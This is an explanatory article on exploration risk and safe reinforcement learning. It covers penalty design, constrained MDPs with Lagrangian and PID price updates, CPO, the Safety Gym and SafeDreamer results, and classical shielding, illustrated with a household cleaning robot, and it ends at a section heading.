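# Exploration risk in long tasks and the limits of reinforcement learning under safety constraints

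## What exploration risk is, and why long tasks raise it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and observing what follows. The agent receives a numerical score, called the reward, rather than the correct decisions, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The method has produced superhuman play at Go and controllers for complex robots. But an agent that learns by trial and error must make errors, and outside a game an error can injure someone, break a machine or end the task. Exploration risk is the chance of harm from actions that the agent tries in order to learn what they do.

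The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents its subject as decision-making under uncertainty, delayed consequences, constraints and limited information. A household robot faces all of these. For example, a robot cleaning the upper floor of a house must cover several rooms, keep away from the stairs and save enough charge to return to its dock.

At each step the robot is in some state, consisting of its position, its battery level and the list of rooms already clean. It takes an action, such as moving one tile forward or turning left, then receives a reward, say one point for every newly cleaned tile, and enters a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one cleaning run, from leaving the dock to the end of the task, and a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in that run. The horizon, written H, is the number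 of steps the run lasts, or the number over which the robot counts consequences.

The goal is to maximize the average return, which is the total reward of an episode. Most methods use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to weigh later rewards less than earlier ones, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

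To improve, the robot has to try things that its present policy would not choose. The simplest method, called epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that methods like this make no attempt to avoid danger. More elaborate methods, in which the agent pursues one exploratory plan over many steps, could do greater harm than scattered random moves, because an agent that sticks to a bad plan goes further astray. Even the action that looks best is partly an experiment. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that an agent that is uncertain how its surroundings behave is uncertain about the result of every action, so every interaction is to some degree exploratory.

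### Why a penalty comes too late

An untrained robot has no reason to treat moving forward at the top of the stairs differently from moving forward in the hall, so it will learn the difference by falling. Model-free agents learn which actions lead to reward without building a predictor of what the actions do. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state that, without prior knowledge, such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. They trained agents on three Atari games and declared certain outcomes catastrophic, such as letting the paddle in Pong get close to the bottom of the screen. With nobody intervening, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. An agent with a good model of its world might foresee some harms without trying the actions that cause them, as chemists avoid substances to which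 no one has been exposed, but it would first have to acquire the model.

Subtracting points for a fall teaches the robot only after its first fall, and the designer still has to choose the size of the penalty. Suppose a short cut across the landing lets the robot clean five more tiles per run, at one point each, and raises the chance of a fall by one in a hundred. Leaving aside the reward lost when a fall ends the run, the short cut raises the expected score unless the penalty exceeds 5 ÷ 0.01 = 500 points. If the added chance is one in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed 5,000. The designer knows neither the gain in tiles nor the added chance of a fall before training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of test environments, makes the same argument about a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the trips pay well enough, the car earns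 more by driving recklessly, even after the fines.

Making the penalty very large can work in theory. In a worked example in *Safe Value Functions* (2021), a penalty of 1 left some dangerous regions with a higher value (the estimated return from a state) than safe ones. With a penalty of 111, two orders of magnitude above the reward, no dangerous region had a higher value than a safe one. *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether some finite penalty always suffices for controllers with a fixed set of adjustable parameters, which are the kind used in practice. Ray, Achiam and Amodei also warn, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that an agent may fail to learn anything if the penalty is too severe. A cleaning robot, for example, might never leave its dock.

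Agents built on neural networks can also forget the dangers they have learned to avoid. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the expected return of each action and usually train on a store of recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of the store. The network's estimates then drift, and the agent repeats the mistake. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for every state does not forget in this way, but such tables are impractical for inputs as varied as camera images.

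Saunders and colleagues saw the effect under favourable conditions. For the first hours of training, a person blocked every catastrophic action. After that, the agent only received a penalty for them. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty above the best return possible in a whole episode, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. The rate of catastrophes fell to a low level and, as far as they could tell, stayed there without approaching zero. In a companion test on Pong, an agent that had already mastered the game still gave a catastrophic action a probability that ranged from one in a billion to 0.3.

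### What length adds

Short tasks carry exploration risk too. Even a robot that had to clean one landing in ten steps would face it. Long tasks add delayed harm, rare success and accumulating risk, which are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together.

The battery example shows delayed harm most clearly. The robot sets off for the far bedroom with too little charge, cleans for 400 steps and stops out of reach of its dock. It made no mistake in the last 50 steps, and no other action during them would have helped. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value Saunders and colleagues used, a penalty 400 steps after a decision counts for less than 2% of its full size when the robot decides. Setting γ at 0.999 raises that to 67%, but the return then includes the effects of many more chance events, so the robot needs more runs to tell a bad decision from bad luck.

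Saunders and colleagues distinguish harms that an agent can avoid by a last-moment correction from those it cannot. In Pong, a player who is about to lose a point often made the critical error hundreds of frames earlier. The researchers limited their experiments to the first kind of harm, which is easier to prevent. Lipton and colleagues met the same difficulty when they trained a second network to predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a set number of steps. When they set that number too low, the network predicted a catastrophe only in states where it was already inevitable.

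Stairs do not pose this problem, because the robot can avoid a fall by taking one step back from the edge. A robot can therefore be good at avoiding falls but very bad at managing its charge.

Rare success adds to the risk because each failed attempt is another chance to cause harm. Suppose the way back to the dock takes 20 particular moves in a row, each in one of four possible directions. A robot moving at random makes all 20 with probability (1/4)²⁰, about one in a trillion. Real tasks are easier, because many routes lead to the dock and partial progress often earns some reward. When partial progress earns nothing, learning can take a great deal of experience. Saunders and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the learning algorithms of the day might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges in the game Montezuma's Revenge.

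Accumulating risk is a matter of arithmetic. Let the robot act at random at one step in ten (ε = 0.1), and let one random action in a hundred take it over the edge. The chance of a violation is then 0.1% per step, which sounds small. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in H steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᴴ

where p is the chance per step. Over 10 steps this comes to about 1%, and over 1,000 steps to 63%. Running the formula backwards gives the risk per step that a designer can afford.

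| Steps in the episode | Chance of at least one violation, at 0.1% per step | Chance per step that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | about 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 0.001% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | about 0.0001% |

Real agents can fall in the third row. Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent attempted a catastrophic action about once in 100,000 frames (0.001% per frame), or about once in 100 episodes.

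The robot could reduce its per-step risk to 0.001% by exploring less. If ε is 0.001 instead of 0.1, and all else is equal, the risk over a 1,000-step run drops from 63% to 1%. But the robot then tries an average of one random action per run instead of a hundred, so it will take far longer to discover anything new, such as a route to the dock. Exploring less therefore limits the risk that accumulates over a long task, but makes success, which is already rare, even rarer.

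The assumption that steps are independent may not hold. If the stair sensor is faulty in one run out of a thousand, and every step of such a run counts as a violation, the chance of a violation is 0.1% per step and also 0.1% per run, however long the run. In general, the risk for a whole run lies between the largest risk at any one step and the sum of the risks at all steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the upper limit in the form that designers use: the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. A designer who divides an allowance of 1% equally over 1,000 steps, 0.001% to each, therefore keeps the total risk within 1% even if the steps are dependent, but makes the system more cautious than necessary when violations tend to cluster.

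The number of steps is also a poor measure of danger, because a thousand extra steps in a closed room with no stairs add nothing to the risk of a fall. The formula applies only to steps at which something can go wrong, and how quickly their number grows with the length of the task depends on the environment.

### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

The risks discussed so far are for a single run, but learning takes many runs. If the robot needs 1,000 practice runs and each carries a 1% chance of a fall, it will fall about ten times on average, and the chance that it never falls is less than one in 20,000. It may end up with an excellent policy that always keeps it away from the stairs, but whether we call the result safe depends on whether we count the falls during training.

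Many benchmark comparisons judge an algorithm by the return and cost of its final policy, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes. Cost is a number, separate from reward, that records harm or rule-breaking at each step. Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the average cost over the whole of training, because any measure of safe exploration has to account for all of the agent's actual experience. Some algorithms do not claim to be safe during training. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that its method ensures safety only once learning has converged on a solution. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats stricter problems, in which the constraint must hold with probability 1 from the start of training.

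An agent can attempt catastrophes while it trains even if its policy, once frozen and run without randomness, attempts none. Saunders and colleagues found this in Pong when they tested whether an agent's repeated attempts came from randomness in its choices or from continued learning. Removing the randomness while learning continued raised the rate from 0.012 attempts per episode to 0.079. Stopping the learning but keeping the randomness lowered it to 0.003, and removing both brought it to zero. Most of the danger therefore came from the policy changing during training, which an evaluation of the frozen, deterministic policy would have missed.

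Risk also adds up over these changes of policy, by the same sum-of-risks rule that applies to steps. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how far their method can exceed its constraint in training. The limit holds through K successive updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the failure chance they allow for each update.

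An agent that behaved safely in training may still cause harm afterwards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of its cleaning robot moving from a factory to an office, where the harsh materials that worked well on the factory floor would cause a lot of damage. Mestres and colleagues state more generally that standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety during training or after deployment.

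### What a safety limit can mean

Before anyone can promise safety at either stage, they have to say what the limit applies to. Wachi and colleagues review seven common formulations and several rarer ones. For present purposes they come down to four kinds, where c is the cost at each step and d the cost budget, the most cost that may accumulate over an episode:

- Expected total cost: the sum of c over an episode, averaged over many episodes, stays at or below d.
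- Limit on each trajectory: the sum of c stays at or below d in every single episode, or in all but a stated small share of them.
- Limit at each step: c stays at or below a threshold at every step, and the threshold may change as the episode goes on.
- Temporal rule: a statement about order in time holds throughout, such as "always avoid A until B".

For the robot, the first might allow an average of two bumps against the furniture per run, and the second no more than five in any run. A speed limit near the stairs is a limit at each step. "Stay off the landing until the stair gate is closed" is a temporal rule. A policy can satisfy one kind of limit and break another. Mestres and colleagues note that a suitably chosen limit on expected cost can enforce a limit on the probability of harm over a whole episode, but that the two are not equivalent.

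### Four views of the remedy

Researchers who agree on the problem still disagree about what to do. Some would limit the total violations over a task, using a learning algorithm that raises or lowers the penalty for a violation until the average run stays within the limit. The constrained Markov decision process formalises this approach. Others would block unsafe actions as the policy chooses them, so that a command to drive over the edge never reaches the wheels, whatever the policy has learned or forgotten. A third group would shorten the task by dividing it into options, which are behaviours lasting several steps, such as "clean this room", and into subgoals, such as "be at the bedroom door with half the charge left". Others hold that safe exploration needs outside knowledge, in the form of demonstrations, a map, a simulator or a person on watch, because a robot that discovers a trap (a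 state from which it cannot return) by entering it cannot use what it learned to avoid it.

These views are partly compatible, and a working robot might use all of them, but they differ on four questions of fact. The first is whether length itself is the obstacle, or whether long tasks just tend to contain more stairs and harder searches. The second is whether staying within a limit on average is enough, since an average can hide a disastrous run. The third is whether dividing a task makes the whole task safer, since a robot can clean each of five rooms well and still run out of battery over all five. The fourth is whether the risky part of the practice can be confined to simulators and test environments, so that the ten falls happen where nobody can be hurt.

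## The case for limiting the total cost of a task

The owner of a cleaning robot can probably say how many bumps against the furniture she would accept in a run, but would find it much harder to say how many clean tiles one bump is worth. For this reason, some researchers set a limit on the total cost of a task and let the learning algorithm find the behaviour that earns the most reward within that limit.

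The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trace it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions and rewards, together with the probability of each transition between states and of starting in each state. The constrained version adds a cost for each transition and a budget d. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the agent has to

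maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A task may have several costs, each with its own budget. Achiam and colleagues discount costs the same way as rewards, so a late bump uses up less of the budget than an early one. Ray and colleagues add up an episode's costs without discounting, which makes more sense for a long task in which late harm is as bad as early harm.

If there are few states and actions and the designer knows all the probabilities, the agent does not have to learn by trial and error. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) set out the standard solution in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*. It describes a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

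The best policy may have to choose between actions at random. Suppose the robot's fast route causes five bumps, its slow route causes one, and the limit is an average of two per run. Taking the fast route on a quarter of runs meets the limit exactly (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2), although every run on the fast route causes more than two bumps. Whether limiting the average is good enough is a separate dispute.

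### Why set a budget and not a penalty

Ray and colleagues describe the general problem behind the example of the short cut past the stairs, which is that nobody can work out and check before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. In its self-driving car example, OpenAI proposes choosing an acceptable collision rate and letting the algorithm adjust the penalty until the car meets that rate.

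Achiam and colleagues tested how much the choice of penalty matters. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, for running in a wide circle, and assigned a cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a fixed penalty of 1, the ant earned reward but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. A designer guessing a value between 1 and 50 would probably have missed the useful range.

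The right penalty also depends on the units of the reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right penalty ten times as large. The budget stays the same. Ray and colleagues add that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further brings no benefit. A budget can be set at that point, whereas a fixed penalty still applies to any cost below it.

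Someone still has to define the cost. Ray and colleagues report the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. If the robot's cost counts bumps against chairs but not against the cat, limiting the cost will not protect the cat. They answer that methods for learning a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost. They also conjecture that costs transfer better between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. That is a reason to keep the reward and the cost separate, but the algorithms below will still enforce a limit on a badly defined cost.

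### How the price adjusts

The most common way to solve a CMDP by trial and error is the Lagrangian method. It turns the budget back into a penalty, but one that the algorithm sets for itself. The penalty per unit of cost is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and it works like a price. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy for a while on reward minus λ times cost.
2. Run the policy for a batch of episodes and measure the average total cost.
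3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(cost − d)), where η is a small step size.

Suppose each step in which the robot touches the furniture has a cost of 1, the budget is d = 25 per run, η = 0.02 and λ starts at 0. Its measured costs in three rounds are 60, 45 and 10.

| Round | λ during training | Measured cost | Cost minus budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | +35 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 45 | +20 | 1.1 |
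| 3 | 1.1 | 10 | −15 | 0.8 |

In the first round the robot receives no penalty for contact, and the penalty rises only because the robot has already exceeded its budget. In the second round the cost is falling but still above 25, so the penalty rises again. By the third round the penalty is too high. The robot uses less than half its budget, probably by leaving some tiles uncleaned, yet the next round of training still applies a penalty of 0.8 per contact. If the penalty keeps falling while the cost is low, contact will eventually become worthwhile for the robot again, and the cycle can restart.

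Stooke and colleagues observed such cycles, or a slow recovery from overshoot, in a majority of the simulated tasks they tried. They explain them with a simplified problem in which the constraint must hold with equality. Let x stand for the policy's parameters, g(x) for the amount by which cost exceeds the budget, and α for the step size of the price. The two updates together then obey

ẍ + Aẋ + α g(x)∇g(x) = 0,

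where dots denote rates of change, ∇g is the direction in which cost rises fastest, and the matrix A depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. This is the equation of a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. With enough damping the swings die out and the system settles on a solution that meets the constraint, but it may swing through many violations first.

Increasing the step size shrank the swings in the experiments and eventually removed them. It also lowered the return, because the penalty then jumped between extremes and interrupted task learning.

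There is good mathematical support for using a price at all. The Lagrangian method looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

If a policy exceeds the budget, the minimum over λ is minus infinity. If it stays within the budget, the minimum is its return. The best policy under this formula is therefore the best policy within the budget. The algorithm works in the opposite order, looking for the best policy at each λ and then changing λ. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, credit Paternain and colleagues (2019) with proving that both orders give the same value, a property known as zero duality gap.

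The guarantee that Buckley and colleagues prove for their own algorithm applies only to a mixture of all the policies it produced, from which the agent draws one at random. The mixture's expected cost exceeds the budget by at most a small error, but individual policies can exceed it by much more. If half of them cost 10 per episode and half cost 40, the mixture meets a budget of 25 exactly, even though half the policies exceed it. Removing the small error requires many more samples and a policy that stays below the budget by a margin.

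### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training, not just the final one, to stay within the budget or close to it. At each update, their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), recalculates how far the policy can change without exceeding the budget, instead of carrying over a penalty weight from the previous update.

It does this by predicting the cost of a new policy from the experience of the old one. The prediction uses each action's cost advantage, which is the extra future cost expected from taking that action instead of the policy's usual choice. CPO then looks for the new policy with the highest expected reward advantage, subject to two limits. The predicted total cost must be at most d, and the new policy must stay within a "trust region" around the old one, because the prediction is only reliable for small changes. The region's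 size, δ, is the maximum average Kullback-Leibler divergence allowed between the two policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ.

If CPO solves this problem exactly, the expected cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, taken without its sign. The last factor makes the bound weak for agents that look far ahead. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. With γ = 0.999 it is about 141,000 times ε. A version of the update with a stronger guarantee exists, but Achiam and colleagues rejected it because its steps would be too small to be practical when γ is close to 1.

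In practice, CPO also approximates reward and cost as linear near the current policy, then checks the proposed step against its samples and shortens it if necessary. If an earlier error has left the policy so far over the cost limit that no permitted step would satisfy it, CPO ignores reward for one update and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by including in the cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state in the near future.

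"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with a Lagrangian method on simulated robots that ran in circles or gathered apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. If the Lagrangian method's penalty weight starts low, it can fail late in training. The ant robot trained this way stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust. Starting with a very high weight of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit, but substantially reduced its reward.

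### What Safety Gym found

Two years later the ranking reversed. Safety Gym, the set of test environments that Ray and colleagues built at OpenAI, has three simulated robots: Point, which slides and turns on a flat floor; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The three tasks are reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. Each robot does each task in one version with some hazards and another with many, which makes 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random before every episode so that the agent cannot memorise a safe path.

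An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25 per episode. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment. As a reference, they trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, without accounting for costs. They then added an adjustable penalty for costs to each algorithm. The table gives the averages over all 18 environments, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. "Excess cost" is the cost above the budget at the end of training.

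| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost per step over all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The simple Lagrangian methods kept roughly to the budget, but CPO did not. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks its budget below every agent that keeps to it, so CPO ranks lower despite its higher return. They attribute CPO's overruns to its approximation errors and infer that these environments are harder than the ones in the 2017 tests. But they left out the learned predictor of failure that had given CPO its safety margin, and they caution that their hand-tuned settings may not show any algorithm at its best. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy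 Space* (2020) similarly argues that CPO's errors force it to take extra steps to recover from violations, and that this recovery does not always work well.

The low returns are just as important, because a robot that hardly moves can easily stay within its cost limit. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned 57% of the reference return with the Point robot, 37% with the Car and 5% with Doggo. PPO with a multiplier earned nothing with Doggo, although ordinary PPO had learned to walk. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the constrained agents, because the reference agents earned their return by running through hazards, and nobody knows how much a perfect safe policy would earn. Even so, Ray and colleagues accept that the methods of the day struggled to learn safe walking.

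Safety Gym also tests a fairly easy kind of long task. Its episodes are long, but the agent gets a small reward for every move towards the goal, a new goal appears when it reaches the old one, and each contact adds a cost immediately. Nothing in the benchmark resembles the robot that leaves its dock with too little charge and suffers the consequences 400 steps later.

### A price that responds sooner

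Stooke and colleagues kept the simple Lagrangian method and changed only the rule for the price. Engineers would recognise the basic rule as integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. A thermostat that worked this way would keep heating a room until past cold had been balanced by an equal amount of excess heat. Industrial controllers usually add a term proportional to the present error and another that responds to its rate of change, a combination known as PID control. The new price is

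λ = max(0, K_P(cost − d) + K_I · I + K_D · rise),

where I is the running sum of past excesses and shortfalls, never allowed below zero, and "rise" is any increase in cost since the last measurement. The three constants set the strength of each term. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule reduces to the basic method.

The earlier example shows the difference if we set K_I and K_P to 0.02, leave out the last term for now, and add a fourth round in which the cost rises from 10 to 20. In practice, a different penalty weight would change the robot's behaviour and therefore the costs, but we hold the costs fixed to make the rules easier to compare.

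| Measured cost | New λ, basic method | New λ with the proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 45 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The proportional term doubles the penalty after the first violation and cuts it faster once the cost is low. In the fourth round, the cost doubles to 20 but is still below the budget of 25, so the basic method lowers the penalty, while the new rule raises it slightly. Adding the derivative term with K_D = 0.02 brings the penalty to 0.8, so the robot is penalized more for contact before it exceeds the budget again.

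In Safety Gym, the proportional term damped the cycles and reduced the total violation over training in all four environments where Stooke and colleagues tested a wide range of step sizes. It also achieved combinations of high return and low violation that no setting of the basic method had reached. The last term removed the remaining overshoot in a button-pressing task with Doggo. Several of these tests used budgets of 50 to 200, whereas Ray and colleagues allowed only 25, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. A penalty that adjusts faster also cannot prevent the agent's first violation of a kind it has never met.

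### Planning with a learned model

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) note in *SafeDreamer* that when the budget is close to zero, Lagrangian methods often either exceed it or stay within it without completing the task. They attribute this partly to errors in the critic, the network that estimates future cost. Their own system adds a world model, a learned predictor of what happens next.

SafeDreamer compresses each camera image or sensor reading into a compact description of the state. From this description and an action, the world model predicts the next state, the reward and the cost. Before each real action, the system plans as follows:

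1. It generates many candidate sequences of actions, some at random and some from a policy trained for reward, and runs them in the world model.
2. It estimates what each sequence would cost over a whole episode.
3. If enough sequences stay within the budget, it keeps the ones among them with the highest predicted return. If too few do, it keeps the ones with the lowest predicted cost.
4. It generates new candidates that resemble the ones it kept, and repeats the process a fixed number of times.
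5. It carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final set, observes the result and plans again.

The second step estimates the cost of a whole episode from a short plan. If a 15-step plan has a predicted cost of 0.3, the average is 0.02 per step, or 20 for a 1,000-step episode, which is within a budget of 25, so the plan passes. This estimate avoids the critic's errors, but it assumes that the rest of the episode will be like the next 15 steps. The cleaning robot would pass such a test until shortly before its battery ran out. One variant of SafeDreamer therefore also uses a Lagrange multiplier and the critic's estimate of long-term cost to rank the plans that have passed. Another variant plans only during training, in imagined sequences of 15 steps, and produces an ordinary policy that can act without planning.

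Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on various tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a later benchmark of the same type, using either camera images or simpler sensor readings. That is a clear improvement on an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. But the agent may still have caused harm while learning, because the world model learns what is unsafe from the agent's real experience.

These benchmark results date from 2019 to 2023, so they show how the methods developed but do not rank the algorithms of 2026. The older ideas are still used as starting points. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, presents CPO's update and trust region as background for its own method.

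### What the approach does best

A Lagrangian method needs only a number at each step that records harm, not a map of the house, a model of the robot's motors or a list of forbidden actions. The same algorithm can limit bumps, wear on the wheels or noise at night, and a task with three such costs has a separate penalty weight for each. The method can be added to standard learning algorithms and works with large neural networks, where the linear program used for small problems is not feasible.

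A limit on a task's total cost can also address harm that no single action causes. Stooke and colleagues train one critic to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost. With enough experience, the cost critic could learn that leaving for the far bedroom on a low battery leads to trouble, and the penalty would then discourage the robot from setting off. A rule that checks only whether the next move is dangerous would not prevent this. Long tasks remain difficult because the cost critic still has to learn from delayed and noisy evidence, but the objective at least counts harm across the whole task.

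A small enough budget limits the chance of harm as well as its amount. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a budget of 0.01 keeps the chance of a fall to at most 1% per run. But such a budget is hard to enforce from experience. Ray and colleagues updated the Point and Car agents after every 30,000 steps, or 30 runs. A robot that falls in 5% of its runs, five times the limit, will have no falls in about 21% of these batches. After each such batch, the measured cost is zero and the basic rule lowers the penalty for falling. Larger batches make the measurement more reliable, but they also allow more falls before each correction.

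### Breaking the budget while learning to keep it

The main objection is that the agent has to exceed the cost limit to learn how to stay within it. In the worked example, the three measured costs average 38, well above the limit of 25, and later good behaviour does not undo the damage. Stooke and colleagues note that the standard convergence proofs assume the penalty weight changes more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies may exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

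An agent that always stays within its per-episode limit may still do a great deal of harm. The Point robot trains for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. If it spent exactly 25 steps of each episode in unsafe contact, it would accumulate 250,000 unsafe steps without ever exceeding the limit. Ray and colleagues, who recommend the approach, concede that standard model-free agents without a store of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

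Defenders can reply that this depends on what the cost measures. Stooke and colleagues give wear and tear on a robot and its surroundings as an example of a harm worth limiting. A few extra scratches early in training are acceptable if the robot later causes few. On this view, PID control and CPO's limits on each update are progress because they reduce the total damage, even though they do not eliminate it. The reply is convincing for scratches, but not for a fall that destroys the robot or injures someone, since even one such violation is too many.

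Another reply is to learn without live trials. Chen and colleagues study agents that learn only from a fixed record of past behaviour. Their algorithm considers only policies that are close enough to the recorded behaviour, and it aims for a slightly stricter limit than the real one to allow for error. With high probability, the resulting policy's expected cost is within the real limit, though individual runs may still exceed it.

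The guarantee holds for problems with finitely many states and actions, and it requires two further assumptions. First, some policy must satisfy the constraint by a margin known in advance. Chen and colleagues prove that without such a margin, no algorithm of this kind can guarantee zero violation. Second, the record must cover every action the best safe policy would take, in every state where it would take it. For the cleaning robot, a person or older controller would need to have already steered past the top of the stairs, at whatever distance the best policy turns out to need.

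## The case for blocking unsafe actions as they are chosen

A stair gate protects a cleaning robot on its first run, before the robot has learned anything about falls. Some researchers want to protect learning agents in the same way, by placing a shield between the agent and its surroundings. A shield is a mechanism outside the learner that removes or replaces actions it rates as unsafe, or makes them less likely. A cost budget corrects the robot only after it has caused too much harm, but a shield can prevent the first fall if its designer knows beforehand which actions lead to one.

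Shielding also keeps safety separate from performance. A large neural network is hard to check, and it changes with every update. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield is built from a written rule and a model of the environment, and the rule does not depend on what the agent is learning to do.

### How a classical shield works

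Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate the classical method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The agent opens and closes the valve, and has to learn how to save energy, because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designer builds the shield in four steps:

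1. Write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. With G for "always" and X for "at the next step", the limits on the level are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for closing the valve is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), and the rule for opening it has the same form.
2. Build an abstract model of the environment. For the tank, it records the level in whole litres and the possible flows, and leaves out the heater, the reward and all probabilities.
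3. Compute the states from which the agent can always keep the rule. The calculation starts by marking every state that breaks the rule as dangerous. It then adds each state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment could respond in a way that leads to a dangerous state. It repeats this until it finds no more. The states left over form the "winning region".
4. Allow only those actions that keep the agent in the winning region, whatever the environment does next.

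For the tank, the third step examines 602 combinations of water level and valve history. The finished shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could bring the level to 100. It also prevents the agent from closing the valve at 3 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty the tank. The calculation produced both thresholds, which the designer did not write into the rule.

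A shield for the cleaning robot could handle the battery in the same way. If a move uses at most one unit of charge, the dangerous states are those with fewer units left than the number of moves needed to reach the dock. The shield would turn the robot back while it still had enough charge to return, even if the battery would have lasted another 400 steps.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that can act before the agent chooses, by listing the allowed actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice. The second arrangement works even with a finished policy that can't be retrained.

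### What it guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every trajectory obeys the rule at every step, during training and afterwards, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The proof does not depend on the learning algorithm. They also prove that the shield never blocks more than it has to, given the model of the environment.

This guarantee is very attractive for long tasks. A risk of 0.1% per step grows to 63% over 1,000 steps, but a classical shield leaves no per-step risk to accumulate. Each allowed action leads to a state with another allowed action, so the guarantee holds at step 1,000 for the same reason it holds at step 1.

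The guarantee holds only if the task starts in the winning region, the shield reads the relevant facts correctly, and the shield stays switched on. Above all, the abstract model must include everything that the real environment can do. Including things that never happen only makes the shield more cautious. But if the inlet pipe can deliver 3 litres per second and the model allows for 2, the proof no longer applies. The shield is not designed to protect the tank in that case, because its construction treats any departure from the model as a win for the agent.

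The experiments were small. In one, a simulated car had to learn to drive around a block without touching the walls. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster.

### Why checking the next step fails

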